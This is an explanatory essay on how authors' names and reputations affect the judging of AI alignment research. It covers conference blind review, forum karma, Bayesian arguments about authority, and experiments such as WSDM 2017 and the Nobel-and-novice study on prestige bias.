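# Author reputation and anonymity in how alignment research is read

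## Where author names appear in conference review and on alignment forums

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Some alignment researchers send papers to the large machine learning conferences, where reviewers judge a paper without seeing who wrote it. Many also post, and some only post, on two public web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where the author's name appears beside the title. So one reader may know the author's reputation when judging a result, while another judges the same result without knowing who wrote it. Decades before alignment became a research field, sociologists of science were asking what difference this makes, and most of the evidence still comes from other fields.

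Conferences carry more weight in computer science than in most disciplines. According to *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023), computer science researchers send conferences full papers rather than abstracts, treat acceptance as final publication, and rate conferences at least on a par with journals. The three big general machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not see each other's identities. In single-blind review, the older practice in much of science, reviewers see who wrote the paper but authors do not see who reviewed it. *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the operations research society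 INFORMS, uses both terms in the same way. ICML's organizers say they chose double-blind review to reduce the biases that might come from knowing a submission's authors.

### From submission to decision

Authors submit to all three conferences through OpenReview, a website that handles reviewing. The website holds the complete author list, but organizers reject without review any paper that reveals an author in the text or supplementary files. Authors must refer to their own earlier work in the third person.

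Even here, conferences use author names behind the scenes. ICLR allows an author only one submission on which neither that author nor any co-author has ever published at a major machine learning venue, so track record affects how many papers a person can submit. The NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) bars people from handling papers by relatives, by their own doctoral advisers or students, and by anyone they have written a research article with in the last three years. The website also hides a submission from reviewers who have shared an institution with one of its authors over the same period. These rules remove reviewers who know an author personally, but not those who know the author only by reputation.

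Reviewers then bid on papers by looking through titles and abstracts, without author names, and marking the ones they would like to review. Software assigns papers by combining these bids with an estimate of how well each paper fits each reviewer's expertise. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers in 2026, and reviewers who neglect theirs risk having their own submissions rejected.

Reviewers write their reviews while the authors' names are still hidden, although some will have seen a preprint, a copy of the paper posted publicly under those names. NeurIPS reviewers grade quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and state how confident they are. ICML assigns four reviewers to each paper and aims for at least three good reviews.

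The authors then reply, still anonymously, and at ICLR they do so in public. Its schedule put the reviews online on 29 October 2026 and left the discussion open until 11 November. Anyone with an account could join in, but outsiders had to use their real identities, so the only named participants had no say in the outcome. Reviewers and area chairs then had three weeks to talk among themselves.

An area chair is a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads each paper and its reviews, writes a summary judgment (the "meta-review") and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs and the program chairs, who run the conference, check the recommendations. Area chairs have a lot of discretion. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organizers told them that their judgment "largely determines our program". Reviewers' scores settle only the clear cases. In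 *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied 10,289 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 and found that papers with identical or nearly identical ratings could receive different decisions. About half of the submissions (5,313) had an average rating between 5 and 7, the range in which scores did not determine the decision.

Published conference rules are vague about whether area chairs can see authors' names. Under ICLR's guidelines, reviewers cannot see them, but the guidelines do not mention area chairs. The NeurIPS handbook also leaves this unclear. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* suggests that its area chairs cannot see names. Authors there disclose financial conflicts to the program chairs and an integrity chair, who may pass relevant details to area chairs only in a way that keeps the authors anonymous. That rule would make little sense if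 area chairs already knew who the authors were. At the other two conferences, the area chair, who has the most influence over a borderline paper, may be able to see who wrote it.

ICLR and NeurIPS reveal author names after they decide which papers to accept. ICLR plans to notify authors on 9 December 2026 and then reveal the names on every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes accepted papers with their reviews, keeps reviewers and area chairs anonymous, and gives rejected authors two weeks to choose whether to make their papers public under their names.

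Anonymous review depends on the website keeping names hidden. Midway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. This was an extreme case of de-anonymization, which means working out, by any route, who wrote a paper submitted without names. In their retrospective, the program chairs describe reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion that began almost at once. They froze the discussion, returned every score to its value before the authors' replies, and gave each paper a new area chair. That was probably the right response, but it also removed any evidence of how reviewers would have scored the papers once they knew the names.

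A few organizers have tried something between hiding authors' names and showing them. In 2023, the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference hid the names from each reviewer until that reviewer had submitted a first review. The reviewer could then see the names and revise the review.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Forum posts show the author's name at every stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, started LessWrong in 2009 as a discussion site about reasoning. The team that runs LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for alignment researchers, and the two sites share a database.

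Each entry in LessWrong's list of posts shows the title, the author and the post's karma. Karma is the running vote score of a post, comment or user, and LessWrong orders the list by a formula that weighs karma against recency. According to a LessWrong wiki entry by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a "strong" vote is worth from one point for a newcomer to 16 for a user with 500,000 karma. The author's name may be a pseudonym, as jimrandomh is, but a pseudonym with years of posts behind it works much like any other name.

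Alignment forums have no assigned reviewers or acceptance decisions. Readers open the posts that interest them, vote, and comment under their own account names, and the author replies within hours or days. A reader who wants to judge a post without knowing its author has to turn on the anti-kibitzer, a tool that hides names and scores. The Alignment Forum's organizers saw voting as a substitute for an acceptance decision. In the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they list "distributed rating of quality" among a forum's advantages over journals and conferences, and add "peer review" in quotation marks.

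Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but few people can post there directly. According to its FAQ, which dates from 2021 and was still up in November 2026, the forum has about 50 to 100 members, who can post and comment without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Researchers usually become members only once several existing members are excited to see their work. Doing alignment research for a living, even very good research, is not enough. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post, or they can submit it to the forum and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision. If their post is promoted, they can join the discussion of it on the forum.

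Some researchers have found Alignment Forum membership opaque. In a LessWrong thread titled *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the people who handle invitations explained that the team treats an application as one piece of information to weigh, and that they "basically never invite anyone" who lacks either their trust or a long record of good contributions. The stated reason, a fair one, is that members are curators as well as authors, since every member can promote other people's work. ICML also requires its area chairs to be senior, but that requirement governs who may judge papers, whereas on the Alignment Forum the same trust also determines who may publish without asking. Before reading a post there, a reader can infer that people in the field either trust its author or have vouched for the post.

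Alignment work also reaches readers through laboratory blogs, where the organization's name comes before any individual author's. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how a growing share of safety research takes place inside AI companies or at non-profits. A company's name on a post is a sign that somebody checked it, though not necessarily for correctness. One former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigor. This is one person's account of one company, but it is a reason not to treat a laboratory's name as equivalent to acceptance at a conference.

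### What a name can change

An author's name can make a difference at four points. A reader may open a paper because of who wrote it. The reader may then make more effort to understand it, and may assume that a confusing step in a famous author's proof is the reader's own fault, when the same step from a stranger would look like a mistake. The reader may also believe the result more, or less, than the argument alone warrants. Afterwards, the name affects credit, through whose version of an idea people cite and whom they invite to speak about it.

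The *attention effect* is the influence of an author's name on whether, and how carefully, people read a work. The *credence effect* is the name's influence on how strongly they believe a result after reading it. The first can occur without the second, as when someone opens every post by a well-known researcher but holds the arguments to the same standard as anyone else's. A conference reviewer with six assigned papers has to read all six whoever wrote them, so if the names were visible, much of the danger would be that they biased the reviewer's judgment.

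Conference rules and forum habits are hard to compare directly. Double-blind review protects the decision to accept a paper from the influence of author names. It does little about the next stage, when the names are restored and readers have to choose a handful of papers from the 5,355 accepted at ICLR 2026 alone. On a forum, that choice comes first, so a post that nobody opens is never judged.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how such advantages build up in a 1968 paper on what he called the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. He argued that prominent scientists collect ever more recognition, while the work of less known ones is undervalued. Part of his explanation, as Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) summarize it in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, is that readers approach the work of an eminent scholar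 with "special care" and so are apt to get more out of it. Readers do benefit from this care, but they miss the same benefit from an equally good paper by an unknown author. Attention can also improve the work itself, because an author who receives more comments on a draft has more to use in revising it. That seems especially likely on a forum, where most of the criticism arrives after publication.

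Merton also told a story about Lord Rayleigh, the British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1904. Rayleigh once submitted a manuscript that was somehow missing his name, and the committee rejected it as the work of "one of those curious persons called paradoxers" (cranks, in modern terms). When the members learned who had written it, they decided the paper had merits after all.

The committee had the paper both times, so this looks like a credence effect, though it could be partly an attention effect if members skimmed what they took for a crank's paper and read Rayleigh's properly. The story doesn't show whether they were wrong to change their minds. Rayleigh's record was evidence of his work's likely quality, and a committee that received many papers from cranks had some reason to use it. This is also a single anecdote, memorable because the author was Rayleigh. If the missing name had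 belonged to a middling physicist, the committee would have turned the paper down, and probably nobody would have looked at it again.

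## When an author's name is good evidence about a result

Rayleigh's committee was right to change its mind if the members could learn something about the paper from his name that they could not learn by reading it. We can use probability theory to work out how much a name can add, which depends mostly on how well the reader has evaluated the paper.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a well-known alignment group's past results have turned out to be sound, compared with 40% of results from unknown authors. A reader who has read neither paper should believe the group's new result with probability 0.7 and the unknown author's with probability 0.4. The 30-point difference comes from past results, not from anything in the new paper, but it is still evidence, and someone who had to bet on both results without reading them would lose money by ignoring it.

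Suppose that, on a quick reading, a paper is three times as likely to look the way it does if the result is sound as if it is not. The reading then provides 3:1 evidence for soundness. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the reader multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. The group's odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, a probability of 0.875, and the unknown author's rise from 4:6 to 12:6, or 0.667. The last column of the table shows the result of a thorough reading that provides 30:1 evidence for soundness.

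| | Before reading | After a 3-to-1 reading | After a 30-to-1 reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known group | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.986 |
| Unknown author | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.952 |
| Gap | 30 points | 21 points | 3 points |

The gap also narrows for bad papers. If a thorough reading gives 30 to 1 evidence against soundness, the probability that the result is sound falls to 0.07 for the group and 0.02 for the unknown author, so a famous name should add almost no confidence in a result that a careful reader has found broken. The name matters most when reading the papers gives little evidence either way. A reader who learns nothing from reading either paper should still put them 30 points apart.

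### Screening off

In the table, the group's odds are 3.5 times the unknown author's both before and after reading, so the name still matters. The gap in probability narrows only because both results are close to certain by then. Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, made a stronger claim in 2007. He argued that once a reader fully knows an argument, the authority of the person making it adds very little, and he described this as argument "screening off" authority.

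Yudkowsky explained "screening off" with a sidewalk example. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and when it runs the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learns nothing more from hearing that it is night. He argued that expert opinion is like the information that it is night. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and those arguments lead experts to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, which a reader who already has the arguments doesn't need.

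The invented example also shows this if we suppose that the group does better only because it runs a certain control experiment five times out of six, while unknown authors run it one time in three. Suppose too that results are sound 80% of the time with the control and 20% of the time without it. These rates reproduce the starting figures of 0.7 and 0.4. A reader who finds the control in a paper should give the result a probability of 0.8, whoever wrote it, and a reader who finds no control should give it 0.2. The gap between the group and unknown authors disappears because the name was only evidence about whether the control had been run.

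### What the reader cannot check

Yudkowsky thought readers still need authority to some extent. His argument assumes a reader who can follow the technical case. He also acknowledged that a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the written argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument can require intuitions built over decades. If he and E. T. Jaynes, an authority on Bayesian probability, made the same statement about the subject, he thought people should believe Jaynes slightly more.

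A mathematician can check a proof by working through it, but experimental papers leave out a lot, so readers have to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described and mentioned the runs that failed. Alignment experiments are often even harder to check. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model that a company has not released, or look for errors in data that it keeps private, and without the code they may spend weeks guessing at settings. In the example, a reader without this access can see that the paper mentions the control but not whether anybody ran it properly, so the group's record becomes useful again.

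Other readers can read the whole argument and still cannot judge it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), calls a statement "esoteric" when it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice cannot tell whether it is true. A novice may still pick up indirect signs. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply is a poor guide, since good debaters can give one without knowing the subject better.

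Goldman also counts an expert's interests as evidence, so an author's name can lower a reader's confidence in a result as well as raise it. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A reader of a company's report on the safety of its own model has a similar reason to want to know who wrote it.

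Other philosophers are more skeptical of names. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) defend blind review as the default, arguing that an author's identity is typically not good evidence about the quality of a study's methods or data. The group's 70% record would be good evidence for someone with nothing else to go on, but a reviewer has the paper. Ballantyne and Celniker accept that what counts as good evidence depends on what other evidence is available, and they leave each field to decide which facts its reviewers need. So they disagree with defenders of names partly about how much a reviewer can learn from the text, which is nearly everything for a theorem and much less for a test on an unreleased model. They also distinguish judging whether the methods are sound from judging how interesting the work is and how many researchers will take it up. A name probably predicts interest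 and uptake better than soundness, if only because people take up famous authors' work partly for the name.

### Counting the name twice

In the table, the author's name affects only the starting odds, and the reader then updates them on the paper's merits. The problem arises when the name also affects how the reader judges the paper. Suppose the reader finds an unexplained step in the group's method and assumes that such careful people must have dealt with it, so that a paper worth 3 to 1 on its merits feels like 6 to 1. The group then ends at 0.933 instead of 0.875, because the reader has counted its good record twice, once in the starting odds and again in excusing the unexplained step. The unknown author gets no such allowance for the same omission and stays at 0.667. The gap is now about 27 points, nearly as wide as it was before the reader saw either paper.

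Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call the general mistake "double updating". In their model, people interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe, then revise their beliefs as if the interpretation were the evidence. Two people who see the same evidence can end up with beliefs further apart. In an online experiment, participants interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with the model. The experiment did not test authors' reputations, so applying the finding to names is an inference, although a small one.

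One way to avoid counting an author's name twice is to form a view of the paper before looking at the name. The theory conference that hid names until each reviewer had submitted a first review let its reviewers do this. Ballantyne and Celniker describe a similar procedure, sequential unmasking, in which reviewers judge a study's methods before they see its results.

Double counting causes larger errors when several readers rely on the same name. Suppose three people recommend the known group's result to a fourth, who hasn't read it. If the three read the paper independently, and each reading gave a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favor of the result, the fourth can multiply the ratios to get 27 to 1 and raise their probability from 0.7 to 0.984. If the three recommended it only because of who wrote it, they would have done so whether or not it was sound, and the fourth should stay at 0.7.

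Goldman proves the general point. Let X be the event that one person believes a claim H, and Y the event that a second person believes it. The weight of their agreement is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the first person alone. If the second person is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, whether that is 80% or 40% of the time, the second bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. To add evidence, the second person needs some chance of catching a mistake the first missed, perhaps by running a separate experiment or testing new objections.

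The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could treat experts' opinions as independent unless there was reason to think otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share influences, and that a novice can know this. On a forum that names the author of every post, voters share at least one influence, the author's name, and the karma total combines votes from people who checked the argument with votes from people who trusted the author.

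### Predicting quality or lowering the bar

Even a reader who counts the name only once will treat the two authors differently. Suppose the reader relies on any result with a probability of at least 0.8. To reach that threshold, the group needs evidence from the paper itself of about 1.7 to 1 in the result's favor, while the unknown author needs 6 to 1. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, meaning the reader uses a trait, in this case the name, to predict quality.

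*Taste-based discrimination* means setting a lower bar for favored people. For example, a reader might rely on the group's results once 0.6 confident in them but require 0.8 for an unknown author's. At that lower bar, the group's results pass before anyone opens them. From outside, this reader can look identical to one who sets the same bar for everyone and treats the author's name as evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed telling them apart by checking how each group's accepted work later turns out, and Simcoe and Waguespack apply this test to proposals for internet standards.

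Simcoe and Waguespack note that screening by reputation can be reasonably efficient where quality is hard or expensive to measure, even though it hurts some good candidates. Hiring committees screen this way when they shortlist candidates by affiliation. LessWrong users have made the same case for names on their site. In the thread *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, one user describes the name as a quick filter for choosing what to read. Another replies that many posts continue earlier work, which a reader has to know to judge them. The same user adds that high status on LessWrong goes with high-quality posts, so favoring it seldom leads to a wrong verdict. That may well be true, but the thread offers no data, and karma scores could not show whether it is, because the author's status may have influenced the votes.

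Statistical discrimination is only as accurate as the reader's estimates. If unknown authors' results are now sound 60% of the time, a reader who still assumes 40% is wrong and will not find out if they never read those authors' papers.

Being known to an editor can also help authors who are no better, as a group, than everyone else. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a reply to the philosopher Remco Heesen, works through a simplified version of his model of a journal. Authors differ in the average quality of their papers, individual papers vary around their author's average, and review scores are noisy but right on average. The editor knows the averages of some authors, who as a group are no better than the rest. A high score for an unfamiliar author might be luck, so the editor discounts it by a third, and the paper needs a score of 3 to pass a quality threshold of 2. A familiar author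 with a strong record can pass with a lower score. The editor ends up accepting about 5.1% of papers by familiar authors and 4.2% of the others, even without wanting to favor friends.

The reply proposes keeping the names and spending more effort on unfamiliar authors. If the editor sends unfamiliar authors' papers to two reviewers and familiar authors' papers to one, both groups have a 4.2% chance of acceptance. The reply concedes that few real editors know authors' averages even approximately, which weakens the practical case for showing names. Its advice about effort still fits the worked example, where reading the unknown author's paper thoroughly does more to close the gap than reading the group's paper thoroughly. If Merton was right that readers take special care over eminent scholars, they tend to do the opposite of what the reply recommends.

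### Why alignment research invites reliance on names

In much of alignment research, reading a paper does little to show whether its result is correct. Some papers forecast how future AI systems will behave, and nobody can check those forecasts yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), which is about handing alignment research to AI agents, argues that "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" are pervasive in the field and that a human's approval of such work does not show it is correct.

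In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much safety researchers agree when they have only a text to judge. They needed human judgments as the standard for a benchmark that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for short research projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. Because a model wrote every proposal, the raters had no author's reputation to go on.

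When the researchers worked alone, two of them preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised preference, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that other researchers would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time. In a shorter account on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Baig and colleagues give a more conventional estimate of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

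The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, and agreement on an ordinary pair was much lower. If the labels were always right, a judge who matched them 77% of the time would give evidence worth about 3.3 to 1, close to the quick reading in the worked example. At 53%, the evidence would be worth about 1.1 to 1, and the 30-point gap between the known group and the unknown author would hardly change. This conversion is crude because another researcher's label can be wrong, and because a finished paper has results to examine while a proposal does not.

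More time might have resolved some of the raters' disagreements. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* worked out that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by cause, and about a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which closer reading could fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and rereading would not settle those.

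The team also reports a small trial from December 2025, in which they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship program. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The selectors did not know that an AI had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. One ranked last, and the other came 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few to support a general claim, but selectors who had up to half an hour to judge the second placed it in the middle of a field of experienced researchers.

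When work is hard to judge, readers have a reason to go by the author's name, but the name is also less reliable evidence. The 70% figure in the worked example assumed that somebody had found out which of the group's past results were sound. Where nobody can, a reputation rests on the approval of earlier readers, some of whom may also have relied on the name. Track record, another of Goldman's sources of evidence about experts, avoids this problem only where there is something to check, such as a forecast whose date has passed or an experiment that others have repeated. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, for example, examines how well Yudkowsky's early views on AI hold up.

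## Experiments that hide or show the author's name

The worked example described how a reader should use an author's name. To find out how readers actually use it, experimenters have to keep the paper the same and change only what the reader knows about its author. Comparing reviews of famous and unknown authors would not show this, because famous authors may write better papers. The experimenters are testing for *prestige bias*, a difference in how people judge the same work that comes from the standing of its author or institution.

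Few people have tested for prestige bias on real submissions. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, venues usually forbid authors to submit a paper to two places at once, and organizers cannot freely experiment with decisions that affect careers. Most existing experiments cover a single journal or conference, and some contradict each other.

### The WSDM 2017 experiment

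The best-known conference experiment took place at WSDM 2017, the tenth Conference on Web Search and Data Mining. WSDM had always used single-blind review, and its program chairs wanted evidence before recommending a change. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe randomly splitting 242 reviewers into two equal groups. The single-blind group saw authors' names from the bidding stage onward, and the double-blind group did not. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, so all papers were treated the same way.

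Reviewers who could see authors' names (single-blind) bid to review about 22% fewer papers than those who could not, though the reported averages, 19.9 and 24.9, give a figure closer to 20%. Their bids also favored papers from top universities and companies, but a famous author made no significant difference. In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins and Heavlin suggest that reviewers who cannot see names become more engaged. It is equally possible that seeing a name gives reviewers a quick reason to pass over a paper.

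The bigger effects appeared in the reviews. To measure them, Tomkins and colleagues needed an estimate of each paper's quality, and they used the average verdict of its double-blind reviewers. They then fitted a model of the odds that a single-blind reviewer would give the paper a positive score:

Pr(positive) / Pr(not positive) = exp(b₀ + b₁ × quality + b₂ × famous author + b₃ × top university + ...)

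Here "famous author" equals 1 if the paper has a famous author and 0 if it does not, and the other author features are coded the same way. If nothing else changes, having a famous author multiplies the odds by exp(b₂), the *odds multiplier* for a famous author.

Suppose a paper by an unknown author has a 25% chance of a positive review, which is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying the odds by 1.63 gives 1.63 to 3, a chance of 35%. A positive review is then about 41% more likely, not 63%. The effect depends on the starting chance, and a paper that starts at 5% would rise only to about 8%.

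| Author feature | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% interval | A 25% chance becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 35% |
| Top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 34% |
| Top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 41% |
| At least one female author | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | 21% |

Tomkins and colleagues counted an author as famous if they had at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications in all, and 57 people qualified. The top universities were the leading 50 in a global computer science ranking, and the top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. Since the model multiplies the factors together, a paper with a famous author and a top company would go from 25% to about 53%. Tomkins and colleagues also estimate that a top company's name helped a paper as much as a 0.92 standard deviation improvement in quality, as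 judged by the blind reviewers, and a famous author's name as much as a 0.61 standard deviation improvement. But the intervals are wide, and the one for famous authors only just excludes no effect.

Showing names moved reviewers' support from some papers to others without making reviewers kinder or more thorough overall. Average scores in the two groups were close, and the reviews were almost the same length, at 2,073 characters with names and 2,061 without.

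Tomkins and colleagues point out two main limits. The software took reviewers' bids into account when it assigned papers, so the assignment was not random, and single-blind reviewers could see the names when they bid. They might have bid on a paper out of respect for the author's earlier work, rather than for its topic as a double-blind reviewer would. The experiment also ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it did not test how names affect final decisions. Once everyone could see the names, the double-blind reviewers changed 41 scores and the single-blind reviewers 32, not a significant difference. Tomkins and colleagues compared the number and size of these changes but did not check whether they favored famous authors.

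### A statistical objection

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a more serious problem in the analysis. Suppose that names influence no one, and that papers from top companies really are better on average. If a Google paper and a paper from an unknown group get the same middling score from double-blind reviewers, the Google paper is more likely to be a good paper that was scored too low, because the scores are noisy. The ratings of two blind reviewers of the same WSDM paper had a correlation of only 0.38. Single-blind reviewers, who read the Google paper independently, will tend to rate it higher than its blind score predicts, and the model will wrongly count the difference as an effect of the name.

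Stelmakh and colleagues simulated conferences with no bias at all. Under some plausible conditions, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time raised one at least half the time. In their simulations of noisy scoring, they assumed a correlation of about 0.6 between blind reviewers' scores, which was higher than at WSDM. Adding papers makes the problem worse, because a larger sample strengthens the statistical evidence for the wrong explanation.

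They list four more ways to get a false alarm. The model may be wrong about how reviewers' verdicts rise with quality. It also treats one reviewer's verdicts on several papers as independent, which they may not be. Lenient reviewers may be the ones who seek out famous authors' papers when they can see names. Even if everyone bids without seeing names, the software that matches papers to reviewers can assign systematically different kinds of reviewer to the two groups.

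Their remedy is to have all reviewers bid without seeing names, assign two reviewers to each paper, and then choose at random which of the two sees the names. One of their tests uses only the papers on which the two reviewers disagree. If names have no influence, the reviewer who sees them should be the favorable one as often for famous authors as for everyone else.

Stelmakh and colleagues write that they aim neither to prove nor to disprove the bias at WSDM. Their argument applies most strongly to the features that gave significant results, because for those it is plausible that the papers really were better. The WSDM multipliers are probably best read as upper estimates, although they could also be too low. Tomkins and colleagues point out that the single-blind reviewers saw names on the web form but read PDFs without them, which may have weakened the effect. WSDM switched to double-blind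 review in 2018.

### One paper under different names

If every reader gets the same paper, an experimenter can test the effect of the author's name without having to estimate the paper's quality. Tomkins and colleagues describe an early attempt from 1982, in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and affiliations such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through full review, and journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods. The rejections don't prove prestige bias, though people often take them as proof. Nobody resubmitted the papers under their real authors' names for comparison, and reviewers disagree so much that some of the papers might have been rejected anyway.

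Okike and colleagues (2016) wrote a fake study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and had an orthopedics journal send it to 256 reviewers, showing the names to only some of them. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable. Expressed as an odds multiplier, the effect was about 3.1, nearly double what Tomkins and colleagues found for famous authors.

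In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran a much bigger version with a real finance paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, who both also helped to run the experiment. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The team sent the paper to a finance journal and invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, showing them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's name.

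The conference abstract *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review* explains how the team separated willingness to review from judgment of the manuscript. Most invitations named no author. Reviewers who accepted one of these were randomly given a manuscript with Smith's name, no name or Inoua's name. They had agreed before seeing a name, so the name could not have influenced who agreed. About 23 of the 102 reviewers who saw Smith's name recommended rejection (23%), compared with 53 of 110 who saw no name (48%) and 66 of 101 who saw Inoua's (65%). The odds that a reviewer would *not* recommend rejection were about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name as with no name, and about 6.5 times as high as with Inoua's.

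Other invitations named an author, and the name affected how many researchers agreed to review. Among those who answered, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Compared with no name, an unknown name reduced agreement only slightly, but it hurt the paper much more when reviewers judged it. In ordinary single-blind review the two effects would occur together, so an eminent author would find reviewers more easily and get gentler reviews.

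This is the clearest evidence that a name can change how experts judge a whole paper, but it covers only one paper. Nearly half of the anonymous reviewers wanted to reject that paper, so a name could have shifted the verdict substantially in either direction. A Nobel laureate and a novice also differ in prominence about as much as two authors can, and their names may suggest other differences, such as nationality, which the experiment cannot separate from fame.

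Reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, which might have made them more careful or less serious. Some may also have dropped out after seeing an author's name. Among people whose invitations named no author, 19% of those assigned the anonymous manuscript sent a report, compared with 15% for Smith's and 14% for Inoua's. Dropouts on this scale could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 23% and 65%.

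In a working-paper version, Huber and colleagues call hiding both authors' and reviewers' names a "minimum requirement" for unbiased review. In the conference abstract, they say only that their results support the practice in finance, which is closer to what a single finance paper can establish.

### Whether names help reviewers predict

The reviewers who saw Smith's name may have been reasonable to take it into account. Because all the reviewers read the same paper, the experiment shows that the name affected their judgments but not whether it improved them. To find that out, researchers would have to follow papers after the decision, as Becker's test for discrimination requires.

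In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers of 530 academic conference submissions to single-blind review, which shows authors' names, or double-blind review, which hides them. Each submission had at least three reviewers of each kind. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems.

Most of that figure is probably noise rather than an effect of names, since two panels working under the same rules also disagree. Tomkins and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS conference sent some of its papers through two parallel review processes, the analysis suggested that only 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted a second time. Pleskac told INFORMS that differences between individual reviewers were "by far the strongest effect" in the study, whether or not the reviewers saw names. He suggests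 drawing lots among the top group of submissions as one remedy.

Showing names shifted scores for some authors, though not always in favor of those with higher status. Single-blind reviewers favored submissions with more senior coauthors, but they also favored first authors who were PhD students or research scientists. They rated Asian first authors lower than White ones. Male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, and their advantage was larger when names were hidden. But submissions with a higher proportion of male coauthors did worse under double-blind review than under single-blind review. Hiding names removed some of these differences and widened others, possibly because reviewers who could see the names were trying to be fair to women.

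Pleskac and colleagues also found that scores from the two systems predicted later publication and poster quality about equally well. For submissions that became talks, neither the scores nor the authors' characteristics predicted the talk's quality, attendance or number of questions. In an earlier working paper, the team concluded that reviewers' preferences about authors were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

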